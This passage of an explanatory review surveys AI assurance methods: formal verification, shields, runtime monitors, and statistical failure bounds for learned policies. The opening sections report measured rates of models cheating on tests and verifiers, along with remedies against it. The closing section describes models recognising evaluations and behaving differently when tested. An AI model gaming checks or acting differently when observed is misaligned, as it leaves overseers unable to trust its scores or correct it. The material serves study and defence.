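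For this reason, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) chose not to pool the results of the 373 evaluation and safety studies they reviewed in *EvalSafetyGap*. Comparisons between models within one test are safer, but they apply only to that test's loopholes. For example, GPT-5.4 had the lowest average rate of the 12 models in Hack-Verifiable Environments but the highest of the five in the UK test.

### What sibling models reveal about training

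DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training on text. V3's later training relied mainly on supervised examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. In Thaman's tests, V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four types of task.

This is good evidence that something in the later training made the difference, since the two models have so much else in common. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because R1-Zero also lacked V3's supervised examples, which may have taught V3 to work in the expected way. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational.

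Thaman finds the same pattern at other companies. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, cheated in 0.9% of cases and its reasoning model o3 in 11.8%. But those models differ from each other in more ways than the two DeepSeek models do. The two Claude models that scored 0% were also trained partly with reinforcement learning, so it does not always result in a high cheating rate. CyberScoop reports that researchers on the UK test found no link between cheating and capability and suspected that training and alignment techniques were responsible instead.

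Countdown-Code gives stronger evidence about cause because its researchers changed one part of the training at a time. It shows that reinforcement learning can greatly amplify a habit a model picked up earlier, at least in models with up to 8 billion weights.

### How well the remedies work

Closing loopholes has the best measured effect on finished models. Thaman restricted access to files, protected the scoring programs and checked intermediate steps. The average rate of cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). The 0.8% includes only exploits that the monitoring software could recognise.

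More reliable checks can reduce cheating during training. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the supervised examples, Qwen2.5-7B hardly cheated during the same GRPO training and solved about 78% of problems. They had to check every example reliably, but only once.

Penalising cheats during GRPO training reduced cheating to below 20% and allowed honest performance to keep improving. The largest penalty cut the rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Cheating may have persisted partly because, even with this penalty, a detected cheat still earned 0.25 points, while an honest failure earned nothing. In a group of only cheats and failures, GRPO's normalisation makes that 0.25 count as much as a full point. Making the reward conditional on a correct answer, as in the length experiments, removes that incentive but requires a check that the model can't fool.

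Instructions help less reliably. In Kouremetis's study, a strict warning cut the propensity to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more with an instruction than without one. Roth and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding hacks reduced cheating but did not end it. In Countdown-Code, adding a prohibition to the training prompts suppressed cheating quickly, but the stricter version reduced the share of problems solved to zero.

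### What a high training score is evidence of

In Countdown-Code, the version of Qwen2.5-7B that cheated on 96% of problems passed the test at least that often, while the version trained on clean examples passed about 78% of the time. A developer who compared only these training scores would choose the version that solved at most 4% of the problems.

A high training score is good evidence that a policy can produce what the reward measures under training conditions. It is weaker evidence of the intended result when the policy could easily get the same score another way. Models cheat more when doing the task as intended is harder, so a high score on a difficult task needs more checking than the same score on an easy one. Developers can score a sample of runs with a check that training never used and the policy cannot alter. If the training score keeps rising while the independent score falls,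 further training is making the system worse.

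## What can be proved about a policy and enforced while it runs

Scored runs cover only the situations that came up in them. A proof can cover every situation in a defined set, including those no test has reached, but its value depends on what it is about. A theorem about a training algorithm describes where repeated updates lead. A check of a trained network covers the actions it can output with its final weights. An analysis of the policy in its environment covers where those actions can take the delivery robot.

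### Theorems about the training algorithm

Q-learning in its original form keeps one table entry for each action in each state. After every step, it moves that entry towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the table of action values in Q-learning converges to the best achievable values with probability 1. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, a discount factor below 1, and training that updates every entry infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must also add up to infinity, which lets an estimate move any distance from its starting value, and their squares must have a finite sum, which lets the noise average out. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions, but a constant rate of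 0.1 fails the second.

The theorem sets no deadline. With falling rates like these, one-step learning in the 100-state chain would never finish in practice.

Sample-complexity theorems bound the amount of data instead. Azar, Munos and Kappen proved in 2013 that a learner that can try any action in any state needs roughly this many samples to estimate all the best action values to within $\varepsilon$:

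$$N \approx \frac{|S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The formula leaves out a constant and a logarithmic factor, and in the worst case no algorithm can do better. Halving the error takes four times the data, and the number of samples grows with the cube of the horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. On the ten-by-ten grid with five actions, with rewards between 0 and 1 and an allowed error of 1 point, the formula gives 500 million samples at a discount factor of 0.99 and 500 billion at 0.999. Part of that increase is because the longer horizon raises the largest possible return from 100 to 1,000, which makes an error of 1 point a stricter standard. If the allowed error is 1% of the largest return in both cases, the number of samples rises only tenfold, to 5 billion.

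The dependence on the error stays the same when there are several objectives. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ for learning one trade-off under the Tchebycheff rule, again with finitely many states and actions. It also proves that a single round of exploration, of the same order, is enough to compute policies for any number of preferences afterwards.

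A policy-improvement bound covers a single update. Schulman and colleagues proved in 2015 that a new policy $\pi'$ satisfies:

$$J(\pi') \ge J(\pi) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[A^{\pi}(s,a)]}{1-\gamma} - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D^2$$

The average is over the states the old policy visits and the actions the new one would take there. $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage, and $D$ is the largest change in action probabilities in any state. The last term accounts for the new policy reaching different states, where the old advantages may not apply.

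With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $A_{\max} = 1$, the gain is at most $200D$ and the deduction is $39{,}600D^2$. The bound therefore guarantees an improvement only if no state's action probabilities change by more than about 0.005. With its usual setting, PPO lets an action's probability rise from 0.5 to 0.6, about 20 times that limit, before it removes the incentive to go further. PPO often works well anyway, but this theorem does not guarantee that it will.

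### What changes when a network replaces the table

The proof that Q-learning converges assumes a table in which each entry is updated separately. In a neural network, correcting one estimate changes others, which can make the errors grow.

Suppose a single weight $w$ gives the first of two states the value $w$ and the second the value $2w$. Every reward is zero, so the correct weight is zero. The first state always leads to the second. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1, a one-step update for the first state changes the weight to:

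$$w + 0.1\,(0.99 \times 2w - w) = 1.098\,w$$

Starting from 1, 100 such updates raise the weight to about 11,500. If the run ends after the second state, an update there multiplies the weight by 0.6, so training on both states equally often would shrink it toward zero. The estimate diverges only because the data contain too few visits to the second state. This can happen when an algorithm learns from stored or selected experience. GRPO does not use one estimate to correct another, so it avoids this failure.

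Large networks rarely fail so completely. Van Hasselt and colleagues reported in 2018 that Q-networks trained on Atari games often produced estimates above the largest possible return, but they found none that grew without limit.

Results also differ from one training run to the next. In 2017, Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They averaged the runs in two groups of five, and the two learning curves differed enough that a reader could have taken them for different algorithms. An assurance about one trained network therefore does not carry over to a retrained copy, even if the code is unchanged.

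### Checking a decision for every input in a set

Verification of a trained network starts from a set of inputs $X$ and a set of unsafe outputs $Y$. The task is to prove that:

$$f(x) \notin Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

or else to find an input that breaks the rule. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification, because it covers one decision and ignores what happens next.

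Suppose the robot must turn whenever an obstacle is within 0.9 metres. For a distance reading $x$, its network gives "forward" a score of $2x - 0.5$ and "turn" a score of $1 + x$, and the robot takes the action with the higher score. The simplest method works out the range of each score separately:

| Reading | "Forward" score | "Turn" score | Proved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.9 | −0.5 to 1.3 | 1 to 1.9 | No, the ranges overlap |
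| 0 to 0.45 | −0.5 to 0.4 | 1 to 1.45 | Yes |
| 0.45 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.3 | 1.45 to 1.9 | Yes |

The bounds over the whole range do not rule out "forward" scoring 1.3 while "turn" scores 1. This never happens, because the two scores occur at different readings. Splitting the range at 0.45 removes the overlap between the bounds and proves that "turn" always scores higher. If the rule covered readings up to 2 metres, splitting could not prove it, because at 1.8 metres "forward" scores 3.1 and "turn" scores 2.8. The tool would report that reading as a counterexample.

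A better method keeps both scores as formulas in $x$. Their difference is $1.5 - x$, which is at least 0.6 over the whole range, so no split is needed. The most successful current tools carry linear bounds through the network and split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose.

### Why some networks defeat every tool

Many networks consist of units that output $\max(0, z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of their inputs. If $z$ keeps the same sign for every input in the set, the unit is linear over that set. If the sign can change, an exact analysis must consider both cases. With 300 units whose sign can change, there could be $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$. Good tools rule out most of them in large groups, but no known method does this quickly for every network.

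The reason is that a small network can encode a famously hard problem called 3-SAT. It asks whether a list of conditions such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" can all hold at once. Let each input be 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit

$$\max(0,\; c - a - b)$$

outputs 1 if that condition fails and 0 if it holds, so adding up one such unit per condition gives zero only when all of them hold. Inputs between 0 and 1 could cheat, but $x - \max(0, 2x-1)$ is zero only when $x$ is exactly 0 or 1, and the network can add up these terms in a second output. Proving that no input makes both outputs zero then amounts to proving that the conditions contradict each other. A verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on 3-SAT, which makes the general problem NP-hard.

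This is a statement about the worst case. It doesn't mean that the network in a particular robot will be hard to check.

### The size of problem that tools attempt

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools that attempted problems like these:

| Problem | Network | Inputs to cover |
|---|---|---|
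| Turn advice to avoid aircraft collisions | 300 units | Ranges of 5 readings |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 weights | All states in a bounded region with 2 to 6 dimensions |
| Small vision transformers | 2 or 3 layers | Tiny changes to one image |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million weights | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels of one image |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how much a proof about it covers. A proof about a network with 138 million weights may cover only changes to one pixel in one photograph, while a proof about a small controller can cover every state in which it will operate.

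Verification tools have improved substantially. The aircraft problems originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished, but the organisers now allow 116 seconds for each. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties in the main track and found counterexamples to 1,182 others. But on six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, it reached no answer within 1,000 seconds for 2,994 of 60,000 properties.

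Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and an early prototype gave 955. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the boundary can change with the hardware or software. Ladner and colleagues eventually want each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

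Marzari and colleagues compare tools on reinforcement learning policies for aircraft collision avoidance, formation flying, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft. These policies take a handful of numbers as input, not camera images. With images, it is hard even to define the set of inputs. An engineer can write "distance below 0.9 metres" as a range, but no simple formula describes all the pictures that show a person ahead.

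Some tools map the whole region in which a policy fails, so engineers know where to retrain it or install a safeguard. Mapping the region is harder than finding one failure. On one aircraft task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling-based method covered 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

### Following a policy through its environment

A robot can make an acceptable choice at every step and still reach a dead end, for example by turning away from one obstacle after another. Reachability analysis therefore follows the policy over many steps. It starts with a set of possible states and uses the policy and a model of the environment to compute a set that contains every possible next state. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps computed.

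The sets nearly always include states that the system can't reach, and this error can build up. Suppose a robot is up to 1 metre to either side of the middle of a corridor, and at each step the policy moves it halfway back. After one step it is within 0.5 metres of the middle. An analysis that bounds position and movement separately adds a position between −1 and 1 to a movement between −0.5 and 0.5, which gives a bound of 1.5 metres. After ten steps the bound is 58 metres, although the robot is within a millimetre of the middle.

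Keeping track of how movement depends on position prevents this but takes more computation, and splitting the starting set to tighten the bounds takes even more. In nonlinear systems, some looseness remains at each step. Longer horizons therefore tend to give weaker results and take more computation.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested a new tool, CLIPPER, on 12 standard problems with 2 to 12 state dimensions and 10 to 50 time steps. They count ten as solved, but in four of those the safety requirement does not hold and the tool only computed the reachable states. It certified six of the eight problems whose requirements do hold, taking from half a second to over 14 minutes. None of the six tools they compared could handle a quadrotor with 12 state dimensions over 50 steps or a spacecraft docking over 40 steps. If each step lasts a tenth of a second,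 50 steps cover five seconds of a delivery.

#### Requirements that depend on order

Some requirements concern the order of events, such as "whenever the battery is low, the robot eventually reaches a charger". Temporal logic writes this as:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{low battery} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{at charger})$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "eventually". A model checker turns the formula into a small state machine that records whether the robot still owes a visit to the charger. It then combines every state of the environment with every state of the machine and searches for a run that breaks the rule. If chance is involved, it can calculate the probability of such a run.

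The search can cover runs of unlimited length, but the number of states grows quickly. Ten variables with ten levels each give ten billion environment states, and the machine can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Engineers who simplify the environment to make the search possible have to justify the simplification.

#### Barrier functions

A barrier function avoids following every step by finding a quantity that can never change sign. Suppose the robot is $d$ metres from a wall, moves at speed $v$ and can brake at $b$ metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is $v^2/(2b)$, so engineers can define:

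$$B(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

$B$ is negative if the robot is still moving when it touches the wall. If $B$ is at least zero at the start, and the robot brakes fully whenever $B$ falls to zero, $B$ never becomes negative, so the robot never hits the wall. At a speed of 1 metre per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared, the robot has to start braking 0.5 metres from the wall.

Finding such a function is easy for a robot facing a wall but hard for a walking robot or one moving through a crowded corridor. Researchers can train a network to represent the barrier, but a tool then has to verify that network over the entire region where the robot operates. The competition's safety certificates are networks of this kind, so verifying them is harder than their 2 to 6 dimensions may suggest.

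### Blocking unsafe actions

Verification can find a fault in a policy but does not repair it. A shield blocks risky actions while the policy runs. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes the usual construction. Engineers write a simplified model of the environment that keeps only what matters for safety. Before training, a program calculates the risk of every action in every state, meaning the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds a threshold, either by removing it before the policy chooses or by replacing it after the policy has chosen it.

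A shield can therefore protect a robot while it is still learning. In one of their tests, an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. Without a shield, it learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. With a shield threshold of 1% or 0.1%, it rarely slipped in. But their program stores every state separately, so it works only for small models.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) measured the downside of this protection in a simulated drone delivery task with about 87,000 states. The agent had learned to maximise reward and ignore safety.

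| Shield | Chance of reaching a bad state | Share of the agent's actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 100% |
| Classical, no avoidable risk | 0% | 16.0% |
| Built from recorded runs, 5% limit | 5.0% | 25.6% |
| Built from recorded runs, 20% limit | 20.0% | 74.3% |

The classical shield made a reckless agent safe within the model, but it overruled 84% of the agent's actions. These figures don't measure how many parcels would still arrive. A more cautious agent had a 1.6% chance of reaching a bad state without a shield, and the classical shield overruled only 1.3% of its actions.

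A limit on the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. If an agent takes 100 actions that each carry an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Pranger and Könighofer's claim that their shield provably enforces its threshold is therefore too strong for complete runs unless the threshold is zero. In Heck and colleagues' tests, a common shield of this type with a 1% limit let an agent in a power-management task reach a bad state with probability 47.9%.

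They also prove that no shield can guarantee a limit on the risk of a run without interfering with at least one acceptable policy. Suppose a robot is equally likely to enter either of two halls, and each hall has a safe route and one that always ends in a collision. The operator accepts a collision risk of up to 50%. A policy that takes the bad route in only one hall is within the limit, but one that takes it in both always collides. A shield has information only about the current run, not about what the policy would have done in the other hall, so it must either block some acceptable policies or allow an unacceptable one.

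### Switching to a trusted controller

When the environment is too large for a table of risks, engineers can keep a second, simpler controller in reserve. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the standard design, in which a monitor checks whether the high-performance controller may continue or a safe controller must take over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, so it can be simple enough to verify.

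The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still succeed. If the robot moves at 1 metre per second, needs 0.5 metres to stop and checks every tenth of a second, it must brake when the wall is 0.58 metres away, because waiting for the next check would leave only 0.48 metres. For more complex machines, the monitor can use a fast reachability calculation to make the same decision.

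Engineers have used such safeguards on real machines. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) tested a learned controller and a safety filter on quadrotors that imitated the motion of spacecraft. Machine-learning agents have also flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter jet. According to The Air Current, its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, and the system dates from the late 1990s, long before the aircraft carried machine learning. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but did not have to use the safety switch. Their not using it does not show how often the automatic trips intervened.

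### What the safeguard depends on

A shield or monitor removes the need to trust the policy, but it still depends on a model of the environment, the sensors and the existence of a safe action. The braking example shows what happens when each of these fails.

If the floor is wet and the brakes achieve only half the assumed deceleration, the robot still starts braking 0.5 metres from the wall and hits it at 0.71 metres per second. The proof is valid, but it assumes a value of $b$ that is wrong for this floor. Engineers could assume the worst braking they expect, which would double the stopping distance and make the robot slower everywhere.

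If the brakes work but the sensor overestimates the distance to the wall by 0.2 metres, the robot hits the wall at 0.63 metres per second. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider perception the hardest part of the problem. A drone that must stay inside a permitted area can rely on a conventional navigation system, so its safeguard needs no machine learning, but a self-driving car has to recognise other road users, and usually does so with another neural network. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle, other or unknown, so it never worked out her path. A safeguard that checked the car's actions using the output of the same perception software would have had the same error.

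A separate emergency brake with its own simple sensor avoids that shared error but protects against fewer kinds of collision. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which such brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at intersections.

Sometimes no safe action is left. If a person steps out 0.3 metres in front of a robot moving at 1 metre per second, even full braking can't prevent contact. In such states, Pranger and Könighofer's shield picks the least risky action, and the guarantee no longer holds. Preventing contact requires limiting the robot beforehand to 0.77 metres per second wherever someone might appear at that distance. Stopping can also cause harm. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services.

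### What carries over to language-model agents

Current tools cannot directly verify the models that run today's agents. The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and classify small images. According to Marzari and colleagues, the attention mechanism violates assumptions that many tools rely on, and the input can be a history of any length.

Deciding what to prove is harder. One set of problems in the competition involves a small network that should recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers generate paraphrases of a question, draw a box around the resulting points and use the tools to try to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. But a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, so even a complete proof does not cover every way of asking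 the question. A broad rule such as "never mislead the customer" is much harder to express in numbers than this one question.

Safeguards on actions carry over better, because ordinary software can often enforce them. An agent that has no password for the payroll system can't change salaries, whatever its network outputs. Engineers can also restrict it to one folder, cap its spending or require a person's approval before it deletes anything. These controls resemble the drone's permitted area, since they don't depend on understanding the agent's text.

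Temporal logic also has a use here. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may both be allowed, while doing one after the other could leak the file. A monitor can enforce the rule:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{reads confidential file} \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{sends external email})$$

This rule blocks the leak by email, but it blocks every harmless email for the rest of the session too. If engineers relax the rule by having another language model judge whether an email is harmless, the guarantee depends on that model's judgement. The rule also doesn't block a leak through a web form, and no permission system can verify that an agent's report to its manager is honest.

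### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes extending proofs to far more capable systems, using a specification, a world model and a verifier. It argues partly that tests can miss rare failures and behaviour that appears only outside the test, whereas a proof covers every case in the model. A proof is also much easier to check than to find, so a small, trusted program could check one written by an untrusted AI. AI could help to write the world models and specifications too, which would reduce the main burden of formal methods. And developers would not have to understand the network's internal workings if they could verify its proposed actions or put a verified safeguard around it.

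The main objection concerns the world model. Bloomfield and Rushby, who favour safeguards of this kind, say that identifying the assumptions about a system's environment is often the most difficult and error-prone part of engineering it. A proof checker can't detect that a model omits wet floors. Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million, but reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. Then all they can conclude is:

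$$P(\text{harm}) \le 0.000001 + 0.01 \approx 0.01$$

A more detailed proof would not improve this figure. Only better evidence about the model would.

Supporters can reply that a world model can include uncertainty and cover many possible environments. This helps with uncertainties that designers have identified, such as how slippery a floor might be, but not with possibilities that nobody thought to include. Each added possibility also makes the safeguard more restrictive, and it may block most useful actions. A second objection is that people disagree about what counts as harm, especially when it happens through persuasion or many small effects, and better proof tools would not settle that disagreement.

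The objections seem to rule out any near-term promise that a general assistant will never cause harm. They are much weaker where physics or software closely defines the environment. If an agent's task is to write a program, engineers can demand a proof that the program never reads another user's data. Because the proof is about the finished program, it holds however the agent was trained. It still relies on the processor, the operating system and a correct definition of "another user's data", but engineers can examine those without predicting what a language model will do next.

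## Estimating failure rates from tests and use

Many policies are too large to prove anything useful about, or run in environments that are too hard to model. Their developers can still run them many times, count the failures and calculate how high the true failure rate could be.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the delivery robot completes 10,000 test deliveries without a collision. Its collision rate may still be above zero, since a robot that collides once in 50,000 deliveries would pass the same test 82% of the time. If each delivery has an independent chance $p$ of a collision, the chance of $n$ clean deliveries in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

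$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The first approximation holds because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 10,000 clean deliveries, the limit is about 3 failures in 10,000, or 300 in a million. At 50 deliveries a day, one robot would need 200 days to complete the test, and a robot failing at the limiting rate would have a collision about every 67 days.

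The limit is the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible, and the true rate may be far lower. For 90% confidence the 3 becomes 2.3, and for 99% it becomes 4.6. At 95% confidence, one failure during the test raises the 3 to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. A developer who wants to show a rate below one in a million therefore needs 3 million trials without a failure, or 4.7 million with one.

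### How risk builds up over a long run

The risk of failure per step builds up over a run in the same way as the risk that a shield allows per action. If every step has an independent 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

To keep the risk of failure over a 1,000-step run to 1%, the chance of failure per step must be about 1 in 100,000. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 steps without a failure, or 300 complete runs. It is better to count complete runs, because the rule of three then gives a limit of 1% per run without assuming that steps fail independently.

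That assumption can make a large difference. If runs last 1,000 steps, a failure rate of 0.1% per step could mean that one run in 1,000 fails at every step and the other 99.9% go well, or that every run fails once. A count of failed steps would also miss that agents can recover from some mistakes.

Two models with the same average accuracy can differ in how consistently they succeed when a task is repeated. Suppose each answers 97% of questions correctly, but the first always fails on the same 3%, while the second has an independent 3% chance of failing each time it answers any question. If each question is asked ten times, the first model is right every time on 97% of questions and the second on about 74%.

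*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) measured this difference with 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. These models therefore got roughly one question in ten right only some of the time. The single-try figure is enough for someone who asks once, but a company that runs the same task every day needs the consistency figure.

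### Certificates from sampled runs

Statistical model checking applies this reasoning to simulated runs. A program simulates complete runs, checks each against a written requirement, and uses the results to put an upper bound on the chance that a new run will break it. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) requires 99% confidence that at most 1% of runs violate safety. A test with a fixed number of runs would need 459 runs without a violation, because $0.99^{459}$ is just below 0.01. That number does not depend on the size of the network, which is a great advantage over formal verification.

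Two other papers produce certificates from sampled runs. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) addresses buyers who receive a policy as a sealed program, such as a telecoms operator with antenna controllers from several suppliers. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) also tries to map the states from which a policy is safe.

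| | CORE-RL | Probably approximately safe guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 10,000 simulated runs per policy and noise setting | 1,000 simulated runs per policy |
| What the limit covers | Chance that a run fails its task or exceeds its safety budget | Chance that a run breaks the safety requirement |
| Confidence | 90% for all noise settings together | 99.9% |
| Main assumptions | Runs are independent, and conditions match those in use | Sampled runs represent use, and every starting state is safe |

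#### CORE-RL

GS and colleagues tested four policies on each of three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. A policy passed if the upper limit on its failure rate was at most 5%, and only two of the 12 did. One policy for a simulated car failed in 4.6% of runs but did not pass because its upper limit was 5.1%.

Another policy had no safety failures in 10,000 runs, but the upper limit on its failure rate was 4 in 10,000. The 90% version of the rule of three would give 2.3 in 10,000. The limit is higher because the researchers divided the permitted 10% chance of error among nine noise settings, so that all nine limits hold at once with 90% confidence.

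Both kinds of failure need to be counted, because a policy can look good on either one alone. One of the car policies always completed its task but exceeded the safety budget in 20% of runs. The result also depends on the budget, which the evaluators set at a cost of 100 per run. This was four times the average limit the constrained policies had in training, so a stricter budget could only have raised the failure rates.

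The method also gives a lower limit on average reward, using Hoeffding's inequality:

$$\mu \ge \hat{\mu} - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ is the average over $N$ runs, $1-\delta$ is the confidence, and every return lies between $a$ and $b$. One policy averaged 21.7 points, with a lower limit of −278. The gap of 300 points implies that the calculation allowed for a 20,000-point range of returns. The limit is valid but too low to be useful to a buyer.

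#### Scenario certificates

Prashant and Easwaran build a statistical version of a barrier function. They fit a simple function to sampled runs so that it separates states that seem safe from the rest. Because the function is fitted to the same runs that serve as evidence, the calculation needs a correction. If the function has $m$ adjustable numbers and the researchers set aside $k$ of $N$ runs as violations, a theorem from the "scenario approach" limits the chance of a new violation to $\epsilon$ when:

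$$\binom{k+m-1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k+m-1}\binom{N}{i}\epsilon^i(1-\epsilon)^{N-i} \le \delta$$

With one adjustable number and no violations, this becomes $(1-\epsilon)^N \le \delta$, the calculation behind the rule of three. For 1,000 runs without a violation, the limit on the failure rate is 0.7% at 99.9% confidence. With ten adjustable numbers, it is over 2%, because a more flexible function can fit the sample by chance.

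In one experiment, a simulated ant robot trained with PPO had bounds of 11% and 41% on the chance of a violation. Further training from starting states that tended to lead into the uncertain region between two certificates, one strict and one lenient, brought the bounds to 9% and 18%. Further ordinary PPO training gave 20% and 45%.

They present each pair as a lower and an upper bound. The theorem gives only upper bounds, so 18% is the safer figure. Even with 99.9% confidence, that bound allows a violation in nearly one run in five.

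### From the simulator to the machine

All these limits apply to simulated runs. Curcio and colleagues also tested controllers on a real quadrotor and a real cart that balances a pole. They trained the controllers with evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to a network's weights and moves the weights towards the changes that score best. After each successful check, they enlarged the set of starting states and trained again.

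Four versions of a standard deep reinforcement learning method failed the statistical check, although their training returns had levelled off. Even on the smaller set of starting states, they broke a safety limit in about 2.6% to 13.7% of runs on the cart-pole and 5.3% to 47.6% on the quadrotor. The researchers therefore didn't try them on the machines.

The fully trained evolution-strategy controllers worked on both machines, even with a powerful fan blowing at them. A conventional controller with a mathematical certificate failed on the quadrotor when the fan was on. Its certificate was based on a simplified model, and the real quadrotor behaved differently.

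Some controllers that had passed the statistical check also failed later. One from the first stage of training could not stabilise the cart-pole, and neither of the first-stage quadrotor controllers completed its course in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer. That conclusion seems too strong, because the later controllers had also trained for longer. Still, the failures show that a certificate from one simulator may not hold elsewhere.

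The hardware tests were also few. The cart-pole trials covered three starting distances, with and without the fan. If each of the six combinations were run once without failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 39%. The hardware results make the simulator more believable, but they cannot confirm a 1% limit on their own.

### When the calculation no longer applies

The most common problem is that conditions change. In the CORE-RL tests, one policy for steering a robot towards goals failed in about 3% of runs. Adding noise to its actions made almost no difference, but when the researchers also added noise to its sensors, at 10% of their range, it failed in 68% of runs.

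A change in the mix of tasks can greatly change the upper limit on the failure rate, even when every task is familiar. Suppose only 100 of the robot's 10,000 failure-free deliveries went through crowded halls. The upper limit for crowded deliveries alone is 3%. If the robot moves to a hospital where half the deliveries are crowded, its overall limit rises from 0.03% to about 1.5%.

Trials may also depend on each other. If the 10,000 deliveries took place in 100 buildings, and the robot either always succeeds or always fails in a given building, there are really only 100 trials. In less extreme cases, statisticians use:

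$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of trials per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between trials in the same group. With 100 deliveries per building and a correlation of just 0.1, 10,000 deliveries are worth about 917, and the upper limit is more than ten times higher. The same applies to 10,000 test prompts that a developer generates from 100 templates.

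Updates cause a different problem, because the clean record comes from an earlier version of the policy. If developers retrain the policy after a failure and rerun the same tests, a clean result may only mean that the policy has learned those tests. Curcio and colleagues avoid this by restarting the check with new scenarios after every retraining. A developer who makes a small change could argue that most of the old evidence still applies, but would have to justify that claim.

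Finally, a system may behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests, and US regulators announced in 2015 that some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Training can produce such a rule in a neural network without anyone writing it, if tests look different from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones much better than chance, though less well than people. If a system's behaviour depends on that difference, a million tests without a failure limit the failure rate only in situations that resemble tests. Tests built from real tasks and monitoring during use might help, but more of the same tests would not.

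### What driving records show

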